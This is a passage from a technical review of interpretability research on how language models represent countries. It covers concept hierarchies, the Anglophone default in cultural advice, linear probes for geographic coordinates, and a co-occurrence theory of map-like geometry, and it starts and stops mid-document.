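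Park and colleagues test the theory on Gemma-2B with 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimate each vector from 70% of the category's words, and the remaining words fall close to the predicted value. This match disappears when they shuffle the token vectors. Adding the vector from "plant" to "animal" shifts the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.13 on average, and those between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06. The second figure has a standard deviation of 1.22, so the balance between mammal and reptile words holds on average but not for every pair.

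In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that random data give similar results. They invent five categories, each a list of around 100 unrelated objects, and find that these also form simplices and show the predicted right angles. The pattern appears even with untrained token vectors. They attribute this to the number of dimensions and to the whitening the method applies to the token vectors. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02, and a random point almost never falls inside a polytope with few corners.

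The same argument applies to countries. Suppose a researcher groups Japan, Peru and Chad and defines the group's vector as their average. In the null case, that average is exactly perpendicular to the step from it to each country, even though the group is meaningless. A right angle between a continent's average and the steps from it to its countries is therefore not evidence of a hierarchy.

Park replied to the critics on the forum LessWrong, agreeing that the original experiments had too few baselines and describing new ones. One replaces each category's parent with a random category, and the right angle disappears. This answers the point about high dimensions, because subtracting one of two unrelated, perpendicular and equally long vectors from the other gives a vector with a cosine of −0.71 to the one subtracted. A right angle here therefore requires the child's vector to contain the parent's.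 However, a child's words are also a subset of the parent's, and that overlap alone produces right angles even with shuffled token vectors. Park and colleagues therefore estimate each vector from a separately chosen 70% of its category's words. The right angles then remain with the real token vectors, while the shuffled ones give cosines of around −0.2.

Park also disputes the critics' finding that sadness and joy are perpendicular. Their plot did not include an estimated vector for joy. With both vectors estimated, the cosine between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy is 0.68.

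The evidence for hierarchy is thus better than the critics' random categories suggest. The polytopes remain weak evidence, because any set of points in general position forms one. Researchers studying countries can use the better test if they calculate the continent's vector without the country in question. For a continent with 15 countries, the cosine between the continent's vector and the step from it to the country would then be −0.26 if the directions were unrelated and perpendicular, and −0.07 if they formed a tree. The original method would be hard to apply directly to countries because it needs at least 50 words per category, more than most countries are likely to have in a vocabulary of single tokens. It also works only in the final layer, whereas studies of culture mostly use earlier ones.

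A hierarchy may not require exact right angles. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that successive principal components separate the broad categories of a taxonomy first and the finer ones later, in both simple word vectors and large language models. If countries followed the same pattern, the leading components would separate continents, and later ones would separate the countries within them.

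### A comparison with personas

The closest published analogue to a large set of country vectors comes from work on personas, the characters that a model can play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) ask three models to answer 240 questions in 275 roles, such as a bard, a consultant or a ghost. They average the activations over the responses, separately for full and partial performances of each role, which gives 377 to 463 vectors per model. After centring, 4 to 19 principal components account for 70% of the variance. The same number of unrelated, equidistant vectors would need 264 to 324 components.

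The gap is too large to be an effect of counting. Some of it may come from the design, because a full and a partial ghost are two versions of one role, and some from activations varying more in some directions than in others. Roles also differ in writing style, which an average over whole responses includes. Still, the leading component runs from fantastical characters to roles like the model's default assistant, and roles' positions along it correlate above 0.92 between every pair of models. Agreement is weaker on later components. On the third, Qwen and Llama correlate at only 0.56, and Gemma's is almost unrelated to either. A low-dimensional space can therefore have one axis that is stable across models and several that depend on the model.

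No study appears to have published the eigenvalues of a set of country means. Arif and colleagues have released their benchmark and code for 75 countries, so the calculation should be fairly easy. If about 52 components were needed to explain 70% of the variance, the countries would look unrelated. A much smaller number would be evidence of shared structure only if the means of arbitrary groups of the same texts required many more components.

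## The shared centre and the Anglophone default

Centring removes the average of all the country means, but that average shows where a model's activations lie when a prompt names any country. When a prompt names no country, a model tends to behave as if it had named the United States or a similar country. Comparing the average with the activation for a prompt that names no country helps to explain this tendency, called the Anglophone default.

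### Three parts of an activation

Suppose a prompt describes situation r and places it in country k. Its activation can be written as

h(r, k) = h₀(r) + c + uₖ + e

Here h₀(r) is the activation for the same situation without a country. The common shift c is the average change from naming a country. The country remainder uₖ is what naming country k adds beyond that, and e covers effects specific to each combination of country and situation.

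To estimate these parts, a researcher runs each prompt with and without the country and subtracts the activation without it from the activation with it. The average difference for country k is its mean shift sₖ. The average of all the mean shifts is c, and the remainder for country k is uₖ = sₖ − c. The remainders add up to zero, so the no-country state lies at −c relative to the centre of the named countries.

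The common shift may not be specific to countries. Prompts that name a country are also one sentence longer, and mentioning any place may make local customs seem relevant. Adding "This interaction takes place on a Tuesday" to the no-country prompts would show how much of c comes from the extra sentence.

The remainder equals the centred country vector only if every country appears in the same situations. This is not the case in CultureLens, the benchmark by Arif and colleagues. Their main text describes a country's vector as the plain mean, but according to their appendix, they subtract the average of all 75 means before calculating distances. This removes c but not the differences in situation.

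### How far naming a country moves the model

CultureLens contains the pairs of prompts that this decomposition needs. Its 9,261 scenarios come from the Cultural Atlas, a collection of country profiles. For each social norm in a profile, a language model wrote a situation that does not name the country, along with two responses, one that follows the norm and one that contradicts it. Arif and colleagues gave the scenarios to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B in English, with eight combinations of information about the country, its values and its norms. The models either chose between the two responses or wrote their own advice. Two other language models judged whether the advice followed the documented norm, and human annotators agreed with each judge about 86% of the time.

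When no country was named, 40% to 52% of the written advice followed the norm, depending on the model. Naming the country raised this to between 58% and 75%. Advice written without a named country followed the norm 22 to 26 percentage points more often for Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States than for the other 70 countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to between 7 and 9 points. When the models only had to choose between two responses, the gap without a named country was at most 11 points, and in Gemma it was slightly reversed. The default therefore affects the advice models write more than their ability to recognise a suitable response.

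Arif and colleagues also read 45 pieces of no-country advice that both judges had marked as wrong for countries outside the Anglophone group. All but one recommended a specific conflicting behaviour, such as using a colleague's first name, filling a silence in a meeting or treating a fifteen-minute delay as unprofessional. Such advice resembles the etiquette of an international office as much as American culture. The source, the Cultural Atlas, may also exaggerate the gap, because the Australian broadcaster SBS publishes it and its profiles probably dwell on customs that Australian readers would not expect.

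To measure the change inside the model, the researchers take the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer starts. The size of the shift for one scenario is

σ(r) = ‖h(r, k) − h₀(r)‖ / ‖h₀(r)‖

They average this over each country's scenarios and compare the average with the behavioural gain, which is how much the percentage of advice that follows the norm rises when the prompt names the country.

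| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 16 of 32 | 26 of 48 | 36 of 64 |
| Rank of the United States (1 = smallest shift) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranks of Canada, the UK, Australia and New Zealand | 3, 2, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 10, 31 | 2, 4, 5, 11 |
| American shift relative to the non-Anglophone average | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Correlation between shift and gain, 75 countries | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
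| The same correlation without the five Anglophone countries | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

The United States has the smallest shift in all three models, but many countries have smaller shifts than New Zealand in Gemma, so the default is not equally close to every English-speaking country. Countries that move the activation further when named tend to gain more from being named. The correlations also hold among the other 70 countries, where 95% intervals exclude zero in each model.

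The result holds across most layers. The correlation is near zero in the first few layers and positive at most later ones: 14 of the 17 sampled layers in Llama, 18 of 25 in Gemma and 32 of 33 in Qwen. It reaches about 0.70 in Gemma from layer 28 to layer 44 and about 0.75 in Qwen around layer 40, both higher than at the layers in the table. In Gemma, it also dips below zero at layers 16 to 22, and Arif and colleagues have no explanation for this.

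However, shift and gain could correlate even if the model did not place countries relative to a default. If naming Japan changes the advice a lot, it will probably change both the judges' verdict and the activation just before the answer, wherever Japan lies relative to other countries. The higher correlations in later layers are compatible with this explanation.

The American figure has another problem because it comes only from situations in the American profile. The model's usual advice may already suit those situations, in which case naming the country would change it little.

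### Which country an answer resembles

Khanuja and colleagues instead measure the default in finished answers. They give Gemma-2-9B a set of 24 creative prompts that don't mention a country, then compare the sparse autoencoder features of each answer with the centred prototypes of their 22 countries. An answer's closest match is the country whose prototype has the highest cosine similarity to those features. The United States is the closest match for 33.1% of answers and the United Kingdom for 26.9%. If the matches were spread evenly across the 22 countries, each would have 4.5%.

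These percentages overstate what the test can establish, because every answer has to match some country, even though a good answer to some prompts may not be specific to any country. One prompt asks for a recipe for a local dish, but others ask for an explanation of photosynthesis, a day in the life of an astronaut on Mars or a joke that would make a robot laugh.

The method can label an answer American because it has no cultural content. In the paper's invented example with rice, baseball and tea, a sentence about eating breakfast activates none of the retained features, so its feature vector is zero. Centring turns this into the negative of the average prototype, which has a cosine of 0.26 with the American prototype and negative cosines with the Japanese and British ones. The method therefore labels the sentence American. This happens because the American statements in the example activate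 the retained features least. Neutral answers from Gemma would shift towards the United States and the United Kingdom in the same way if statements about those countries activate its cultural features less than statements about other countries do.

When the prompts begin with "I am from" and a country, covering all 22 in turn, the United States is still the closest match for 19.8% of answers and the United Kingdom for 15.5%. The model may be ignoring the country in many of these cases, or the method may be labelling generic English prose as American or British. Either way, the missing country cannot explain all of the original 60%. It most clearly explains the drop of about 25 percentage points in the combined share when the prompts name a country.

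A better version of the test would include a prototype for text unrelated to any country. It would also report how much of each answer's feature vector lies outside the span of the country prototypes, since ranking the countries by cosine similarity doesn't show whether any of them is a good match.

### A universal localisation vector

If naming any country produces a common shift, adding that shift to a prompt without a country might make the answer more local, even though the shift does not specify a place. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026) test this on Gemma-2-9B in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*. They use questions about likely names, home cities and customs, written in Bengali (paired with Bangladesh), English (the United States), French (France), Russian (Russia) and Turkish (Turkey). Each question has one local option and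 one from another country. For the four countries other than the United States, the alternative is always American.

For each country, they subtract activations for questions alone from activations for the same questions with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" added. To build the universal vector for Turkish, they average the vectors of the other four countries. In the notation above, this average is c − uⱼ/4, where c is the average over all five countries and uⱼ is the remainder for the left-out country j. The vector therefore points slightly away from Turkey's remainder, so an improvement in Turkish cannot come from a hidden Turkish component.

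Across the five countries, the model chooses the local option 56% of the time with neither a vector nor the country's name in the prompt, 65% with the universal vector, and 89% when the prompt names the country. The universal vector raises the rate by more than half as much as the country's own vector does. But because each question has only two options, the universal vector might simply represent "not American". Consistent with this, the best strength for the American questions was −2, so subtracting the vector made the answers more American.

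A second test offers one option from each of the five countries, so the model can no longer find the local answer just by avoiding the American one. The universal vector raises the average share of local answers from 29% to 44%. For English questions, the best strength is now +2, and the share of American answers rises from 22% to 37%. If the vector meant "not American", that share should have fallen. The result fits better with a vector that makes the model use any clue it has about the place, which here is the language of the question.

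The evidence is preliminary, as Veselovsky and colleagues acknowledge, and covers five countries and one model. For the five-option test, they searched 28 combinations of layer and non-zero strength and used the best one for each country, which favours steering over the baseline unless they chose it on separate questions. The best strength for the United States also reversed, which suggests that the vector's effect depends on the available answers. The gain in the five-option test was only six percentage points for French, compared with 28 for Russian.

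### Inside or outside the country space

The Anglophone default could mean that the no-country state lies among the countries, close to the United States, or that it lies outside the space the countries span and is merely closer to the United States than to most other countries. The common shift can distinguish these two cases. Its component within the country subspace gives the no-country state's position among the countries, and its perpendicular component gives the distance from that subspace. Every country's mean shift includes the whole perpendicular component, so none can be shorter than that component.

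If the default coincided exactly with the United States, the American mean shift would be zero. The American shifts are 52% to 73% of the non-Anglophone average, but the default could still coincide with the United States because Arif and colleagues average the sizes of individual shifts. Effects specific to each situation, the e in the formula, increase every size. They would cancel only if the researchers averaged the shifts before measuring their length.

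Even without that complication, the sizes are compatible with both positions. If the countries form a regular simplex, Llama's ratio of 0.52 would result from a default inside the country space, 43% of the way from the centre to the United States. It would also result from a default directly off the United States, at a perpendicular distance equal to 61% of the distance between two countries. For Qwen's ratio of 0.73, the corresponding figures are 25% and 107%. The United States could also have a small shift because its own remainder is short. It would then be near the centre of the countries, and the default need not lean towards it at all.

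The direction of the shift would resolve this. A researcher could calculate the share of c that lies within the span of the 75 remainders and compare it with the same share for a left-out country. If the shares are similar, the default behaves like one more country, but if the default's share is much lower, it lies mostly outside the country space. Using the no-country prompts with the added sentence about Tuesday would keep prompt length from creating a false perpendicular component. The result also matters for steering, because moving only along differences between countries cannot bring an outside default into the country space. Appapogu and colleagues attribute much of the advantage of affine subspaces in steering to their offsets.

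The models' behaviour gives some support to the outside position. In the two-option test by Veselovsky and colleagues, naming the United States in an English question raises the share of American answers by 16 to 43 percentage points across seven models. The change should be small if the models treated questions that name no country as questions about the United States. In the five-option test, Gemma-2-9B chooses the American answer 22% of the time when an English question names no country, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked the same model in English for a recipe for a local dish, one of its answers was ribollita, a Tuscan soup.

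This conflicts with CultureLens less than it seems to. A question about someone's home city has no sensible answer without a place, but advice about meetings can draw on general etiquette that happens to suit Anglophone countries. The models in CultureLens also apply that etiquette to people in general. When a prompt states a true norm from a country outside the Anglophone group, and the norm goes against the default, they follow it in 88% to 92% of cases if the prompt names the country but in only 61% to 67% if it doesn't. When one prompt states that most people point with their chin, Gemma replies that this is a trick question and that people typically point with a finger, but it follows the norm once the prompt mentions Samoa.

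## Geographic layout in model activations

The countries around the shared centre could be arranged as they are on a map, and several studies have tried to recover that layout from activations. Most use the names of cities and landmarks because the world's 200 or so countries are too few to train and test a probe with thousands of weights.

### Reading coordinates from a place name

A researcher gives the model a name such as "Osaka" and records the activation a at the name's last token. A linear probe predicts the coordinates from it:

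latitude = w₁ · a + b₁

longitude = w₂ · a + b₂

Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared error on a training set of places, plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty limits memorisation, which is a risk because an activation with 4,096 entries gives the probe 4,096 weights per coordinate. The researcher scores the probe on places outside the training set. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average position of all places.

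A high R² means that a linear function can predict a country's location from its activation. Location may still account for very little of the arrangement, because a probe can use directions in which the activations hardly vary. If 75 countries were all equally far from one another, forming a regular simplex, a probe could match every latitude and longitude exactly, but its two directions would account for only 2/74, or 2.7%, of the variance between countries.

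### The Llama-2 maps

Early attempts used small models. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) probed BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with the names of 3,527 cities and, separately, 249 countries and territories. The probes' location estimates were off by 2,500 to 5,000 km on average, and the probes did no better overall than probes on static word vectors.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) repeated the exercise with far more places and larger models in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. Their world data set contains 39,585 cities, natural features and buildings, all with at least 5,000 Wikipedia page views over three years. They ran the names through Meta's Llama-2 models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes reached an R² of 0.88 with the smallest model and 0.91 with the largest. R² was 0.80 to 0.86 for places within the United States, and only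 0.22 to 0.36 within New York City. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes that were small neural networks did barely better than linear ones, so the information is close to linear.

Some of the names reveal the location, since about a quarter of the world places originally included a state or province, which Gurnee and Tegmark moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". *World Properties without World Models* reports that even static word vectors reach an R² of about 0.5 on these places.

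To test how much of the variation in activations reflects geography, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on only the leading principal components. The probes needed far fewer components to rank places accurately by coordinate than to predict the coordinates themselves. They conclude that location accounts for enough variance to appear among the top dozen components. However, the first several components separated types of place, so a place's type explained more of the variation than its location. Differences between types would largely cancel out in country means computed from similar texts, so geography might rank higher there.

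Distances between countries in a model's activations match geography less closely than probe results suggest. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) compared real distances between 100 countries with distances in the activations of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. For each country, they ranked the others by both measures. The average Kendall correlation was about 0.21, so the two rankings agreed on the order of two countries about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was low although the prompt asked for latitude and longitude, which should have favoured geography. Chen and colleagues could still recover recognisable world maps from the same model with probes.

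### Withholding countries and continents

A probe can score well on new places even if the model has no map. Suppose the model has only a separate label for each country. The probe can learn the coordinates of each country's centre from the training places, then put every new French town in the middle of France. *World Properties without World Models* found that, on Gurnee and Tegmark's data, predicting the average coordinates of a place's true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any Llama-2 probe scored.

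Gurnee and Tegmark were aware of this possibility, so they trained more probes, each with all places from one country left out. A probe could locate the missing country from shared axes of latitude and longitude alone, but unrelated labels would give it no clue. For each place, they measured proximity error, the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. Random guessing gives 0.5.

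| Llama-2-70B | Training set includes the area | Area withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Countries of the world | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US states | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Boroughs of New York City | 0.262 | 0.433 |

The probes for missing countries and states did much better than chance. Plots of the predictions show that the probes put these areas in roughly the right direction but at the wrong coordinates, so only relative position generalised. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. Chance is a lenient baseline, because a probe that put every missing country at the average position of the other places could beat the chance score of 0.5 for countries near the middle of the map.

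At least two arrangements other than a plain map fit the result. If the model arranges countries in a tree, the probe would pick up the missing country's region and predict a point near the average of its neighbours. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that such a hierarchy of labels could explain their findings. The model might instead have both shared axes and country labels. The penalty on large weights makes the probe rely on both, and the label contributes nothing for a missing country, so the prediction moves in the right direction but falls short of the country's true location.

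Liétard and colleagues probed country names for geographic coordinates and tested the linear probes only on countries they had not been trained on, so memorised labels could not help. The probes still had 35% to 47% less error than probes trained on shuffled coordinates. This is evidence against the view that models represent countries as unrelated points, because the real coordinates would then have been no easier to predict than the shuffled ones.

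*World Properties without World Models* ran a harder test on Llama-2-7B by withholding an entire continent. R² fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, so the predictions were worse than always guessing the average position. When the training set excluded the Americas, the typical longitude error there was 152 degrees, about the difference in longitude between Chicago and Pakistan. This failure would be expected if the model arranged places in a tree, with a separate step to each continent.

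Longitude is not a linear function of position on a sphere, so a linear probe trained without the Americas could not extrapolate longitude to them even if the model represented the world as a perfect globe. Latitude is nearly linear in height above or below the equator, except near the poles, so the failure to extrapolate latitude is stronger evidence against a single worldwide map. Predicting each place's three coordinates on a sphere would be a fairer test. It would also be worth running on larger models, since Llama-2-7B was the largest in that study.

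### Country labels and coordinates together

Most of these probes' accuracy comes from country identity, but the activations also contain finer geography. *World Properties without World Models* removed from Llama-2-7B's activations everything that a linear function could predict from a place's country. This took away between a fifth and a quarter of their variance, and the R² of a newly trained probe dropped from 0.88 to 0.01 or less. The new probe still ordered places within their countries, with a correlation of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. R² can be near zero despite these correlations because variation within countries is only 4% of the total variation in latitude, and a correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of that 4%.

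Before the removal, the correlations within countries were lower, at 0.35 and 0.23. Getting the country right improved the original probe's accuracy the most, and this probably obscured the finer signal within countries.

Models' answers show a similar split between coarse and fine knowledge. *GPSBench* (2026) tests whether models can name the place at given coordinates. Gemini-2.5-Pro named the right city in 23.0% of cases and the right country in 96.8%. The much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 1.0% and 59.4%. Shifting the coordinates by up to a kilometre made no difference, which suggests that the models had not simply memorised the coordinate strings. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better on cities.

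A method that needs very few examples gives some evidence for structure shared across countries. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) sum the differences between a few seed pairs from opposite extremes to get an axis, then rank other items by their cosine similarity to it. They report that this recovers geographic structure from output embeddings, the vectors that commercial services return for a text. A few seeds don't contain the location of every country, so if countries were unrelated in the embeddings, places in countries outside the seeds should have no consistent position on the axis. Labels for larger regions could still produce an order, however.

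Gurnee and Tegmark's conjecture combines labels with coordinates. They suspect that models use a mesh of reference points at several scales, such as continents, countries and cities, and represent each place as a mixture of the nearest points at each scale. Such a mesh would be a tree whose branches also have a spatial order. The conjecture fits the evidence well, but nobody has yet extracted such a mesh.

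### Editing a location

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues therefore edited the activations of city names in GPT-Neo and observed how the predictions changed. They took the activation at layer 12 and repeatedly adjusted it along the gradient of the probe's error:

h ← h − ∂L/∂h

Here L is the gap between the location the probe predicts from h and a chosen target location. After 80 steps, the researchers put the edited activation back into the model and had it complete a sentence saying that the city "is located in the country of".

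Moving activations towards the true location raised next-word accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving them away cut it by about 50 points, to almost zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the model was already close to its best performance. But the drop may be large partly because 80 steps away from the true location takes an activation far outside the range that later layers can handle, which would make any prediction fail. An equally large push in a direction unrelated to location would have tested this, but the next-word experiment did not include one.

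In a more specific edit, Chen and colleagues gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires. For this test, they trained a separate classifier to predict the country from the model's last layer. After the edit, its scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but not by enough to change the predicted country.

Country labels alone could produce the same pattern. If the model stores only country labels, the probe's direction is a mixture of all of them, each weighted by its country's coordinates. Moving an activation from Tokyo towards Buenos Aires then adds a little of every South American label and removes a little of every East Asian one. The edit is evidence that the classifier's decision depends on the probe's directions, but it doesn't show that those directions are coordinates. Activation patching copies an activation from one prompt into another,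 so it at least inserts a state that the model actually computes. *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026) applies this technique to geography.

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. They set two of these neurons to zero in Llama-2-7B, one at a time, and listed the predictions that worsened most. The model was worse at predicting climate codes in articles about places without the first neuron. Removing the second often made it fail to predict "Europe" in phrases such as "one of the oldest cities in", so this neuron looks more like part of a regional label than a coordinate.

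### Generalising to places without data

Researchers have more control when they train a small model on an artificial task. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) uses the coordinates of 5,075 real cities and 100 invented ones, and identifies each city only by a random number. The numbers give no hint of a city's country or language, so any map the model learns must come from the tasks.

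*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) also trains small models on tasks about cities. In one experiment, the researchers convert each city's true coordinates into a vector and add it to the residual stream throughout training. The score for generalising after fine-tuning rises from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffle the coordinates, each city still has its own consistent vector, but the score stays at 0.17. A distinct vector for each city was therefore enough to learn the training examples but not to generalise from them. Because the researchers supplied the coordinates, the experiment shows that a map can help a model generalise, but not that language models learn one.

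Training on spatial data doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can recover a map from a model's activations. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025), a linear probe's error is about six times as large in a model trained on shortest routes as in the comparison model. Probe scores should also be compared with those from an untrained model. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) recovers the coordinates of Manhattan intersections with an R² of 0.988, but a network with random weights reaches about 0.5.

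In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test generalisation in pretrained models with 9 to 20 billion parameters. They fine-tune the models on text from Airbnb listings to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, and withhold whole areas of each city. The models receive each location either as written coordinates or as a continuous vector in which nearby places have similar values.

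Written coordinates worked best overall for locations in the training data. In the withheld areas, continuous vectors did better in all six combinations of model and city, but their scores for similarity to the real descriptions, which were around 0.55, were only 0.002 to 0.020 higher. Both formats beat copying the descriptions of the four nearest training locations, so the models had learned more than a list of places. But when Chu and colleagues grouped locations by their activations before fine-tuning, the groups were scattered almost randomly across Los Angeles. A model can therefore have a usable layout of the world's countries without having one for the neighbourhoods of a large city.

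### From places to customs

The studies of geography and the studies of culture take their activations from different texts.

| Study | Text given to the model | What the activations represent |
|---|---|---|
| Liétard and colleagues | A name in a short sentence such as "He lives in X" | Cities and countries, separately |
| Gurnee and Tegmark | A name, alone or after a short prompt | Cities, natural features and buildings |
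| Chen and colleagues | A city name in a sentence about its coordinates or country | Cities, which they also group by country |
| Arif and colleagues | A social situation and the name of a country | A country name together with customs |
| Khanuja and colleagues | Statements about customs, about half without the country's name | Customs, with and without a name |

A probe trained on some kinds of places also works on others. When Gurnee and Tegmark withheld one kind of place, such as natural features, from the probe's training data, the proximity error for Llama-2-70B rose only from 0.113 to 0.147. Texts about customs differ much more from place names than one kind of place differs from another, and no published study seems to have applied a probe trained on place names to activations from such texts.

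Names and customs can activate different parts of the same model. Khanuja and colleagues catalogued sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-9B, including one at layer 3 that responds to the word "Indian" and one at layer 9 that responds to Mexican cuisine and other cultural elements. Most of the country features listed from the first 16 layers respond to names and nationality words. A model could therefore place Australia near Indonesia when it processes country names and near Britain when it processes advice about meetings.

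To test the carry-over, a researcher could train a probe on city names and apply it to country means from statements that contain no place names. Accurate predictions would not be enough to show that the model arranges customs by geography, because a sentence about gelato may lead the model to infer Italy and, from that, Italy's location. The researcher should therefore also measure how much of the spread between these country means lies along the probe's two directions. If the share is small and countries with similar customs remain close after those directions are removed, the model's arrangement of customs reflects more than geography.

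## Why co-occurrence in text can produce a map

Probes can recover the coordinates of places from a language model's activations, even though the model learns from text rather than maps. One explanation is that nearby places appear together in text more often than distant ones, so the statistics of text reflect where places are relative to each other. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical theory that predicts the shape places should form in a model's representations and how much of their variation each dimension should hold.

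### From word counts to coordinates

The theory starts with static word vectors, which models such as word2vec learn from the words that appear near each word. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and let Pᵢⱼ be the frequency with which words i and j appear close together (within 16 words in the paper). If the two words were unrelated, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M measures the departure from this:

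Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

Every entry lies between −2 and 2. The entry for "Japan" and "Korea" is 1 if they appear together three times as often as expected by chance, and −0.67 if they appear together half as often as expected.

Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that word2vec approximately finds vectors whose dot products match the entries of M. These vectors come from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector assigns one number to each word, and multiplying the eigenvector by M only rescales it by a factor λ, the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector gives one coordinate of a word's vector, which is the word's number in that eigenvector times √λ. Similarly, PCA on the vectors for a set of words, such as country names, finds the eigenvectors of their part of M after centring.

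Because the dot products match the entries, the squared distance between two word vectors is

‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖² = Mᵢᵢ + Mⱼⱼ − 2Mᵢⱼ

Words that co-occur more often therefore end up closer together. The exact match requires enough dimensions and no negative eigenvalues. On Wikipedia, roughly half the eigenvalues are negative, so the second condition fails. Karkada and colleagues show that the argument still works if the distance assumption below also holds for a modified matrix with all eigenvalues made positive. The predicted component sizes are then usually wrong in absolute terms but right relative to each other.

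### Places on a ring

The central assumption is that M depends only on the distance between two places, so Mᵢⱼ = C(dᵢⱼ) for some function C, called the kernel. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving every place by the same amount leaves the statistics unchanged. The assumption rules out special ties between particular places.

The simplest case is a ring of evenly spaced places. Longitude is a loop of this kind, as Feuerstein and colleagues point out. To find the eigenvectors, take a wave cos(kx), where x is a place's position and a whole number of waves fits around the ring. Multiplying by M replaces the value at x with a weighted sum over the places at every step s from x:

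Σ C(s) cos(k(x + s)) = cos(kx) Σ C(s) cos(ks) − sin(kx) Σ C(s) sin(ks)

The kernel is the same in both directions, so the last sum is zero. This leaves the original wave multiplied by a constant, Σ C(s) cos(ks), so the wave is an eigenvector and the constant is its eigenvalue. The sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue, so each frequency contributes two equally large components, which together place the points on a circle.

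The kernel determines how much each frequency matters. Karkada and colleagues find that co-occurrence between months and between years on Wikipedia declines roughly exponentially with the time between them. Suppose co-occurrence between places on a ring of circumference 2 declines exponentially with distance, so that the kernel is the sum of exp(−d/σ) over all routes around the ring from one place to another, where d is the length of the route. With many places, the squared amplitude of frequency n is 2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²). For σ = 1, when the decay distance is half the circumference, this is 2/(1 + π²n²).

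| Frequency | Squared amplitude | Share of variance | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.184 | 59% | 59% |
| 2 | 0.049 | 16% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.022 | 7% | 82% |
| 4 | 0.013 | 4% | 86% |

The first two components trace a circle, and the next two trace it twice. Four components explain 70% of the variance, and the participation ratio is about 5.3. For 75 unrelated countries, it takes 52 components to explain as much, and the ratio is 74. The remaining components contain finer detail about the same positions, not noise, so the ring extends into many dimensions even though each place on it needs only one coordinate.

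A shorter decay distance spreads the variance over more frequencies. At σ = 0.1, the first frequency accounts for only 20% of it. If σ is so small that each place co-occurs above chance only with itself, all the eigenvalues are equal and the places form a regular simplex, with every pair the same distance apart. Shortening σ thus gradually turns a distance-based map into a set of unrelated labels.

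These waves also let a probe recover coordinates, because it can add them up to approximate position, as a Fourier series does. For an evenly spaced two-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, Karkada and colleagues prove a bound on the probe's squared error that halves when the number of components quadruples. A few slow waves can put places in roughly the right order, but exact coordinates need many more. Gurnee and Tegmark found this pattern in Llama-2.

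### Evidence from American states

Karkada and colleagues test the theory's geographic side on the 48 contiguous US states. The states are unevenly spaced, so the exact formulas don't apply, and the researchers calculate the eigenvectors numerically from a matrix filled in using only the distances between the states' centres and an exponential kernel. They compare these eigenvectors with components from word vectors trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, a text embedding model, and the activations of Gemma-2-2B for prompts such as "The location of the US state New York".

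On maps of the states, the leading components vary slowly across the country in all three, much as the theory predicts. For Gemma, the researchers left out the largest component because it mainly reflected tokenization rather than geography, separating states with two-token names, such as New York and West Virginia, from the rest.

The researchers compared the maps visually, without a score for how well they agree, and chose the kernel's parameters by eye. They also report that the similarities between states contain signals besides distance. States are also a favourable case because they share a main language, a currency and a federal government. Countries differ in all three, so distance should explain less of their co-occurrence.

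### From a ring to a sphere

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including that of a sphere. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two points on a sphere, the components are spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of sine and cosine waves. There are 2ℓ + 1 harmonics of each degree ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the components form blocks of 3, 5, 7 and more dimensions. The eigenvalues within a block are equal because rotating the sphere leaves co-occurrence unchanged but mixes the harmonics of each degree with one another.

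The first block is the ordinary sphere, with each point's x, y and z coordinates. The blocks' sizes depend on the kernel:

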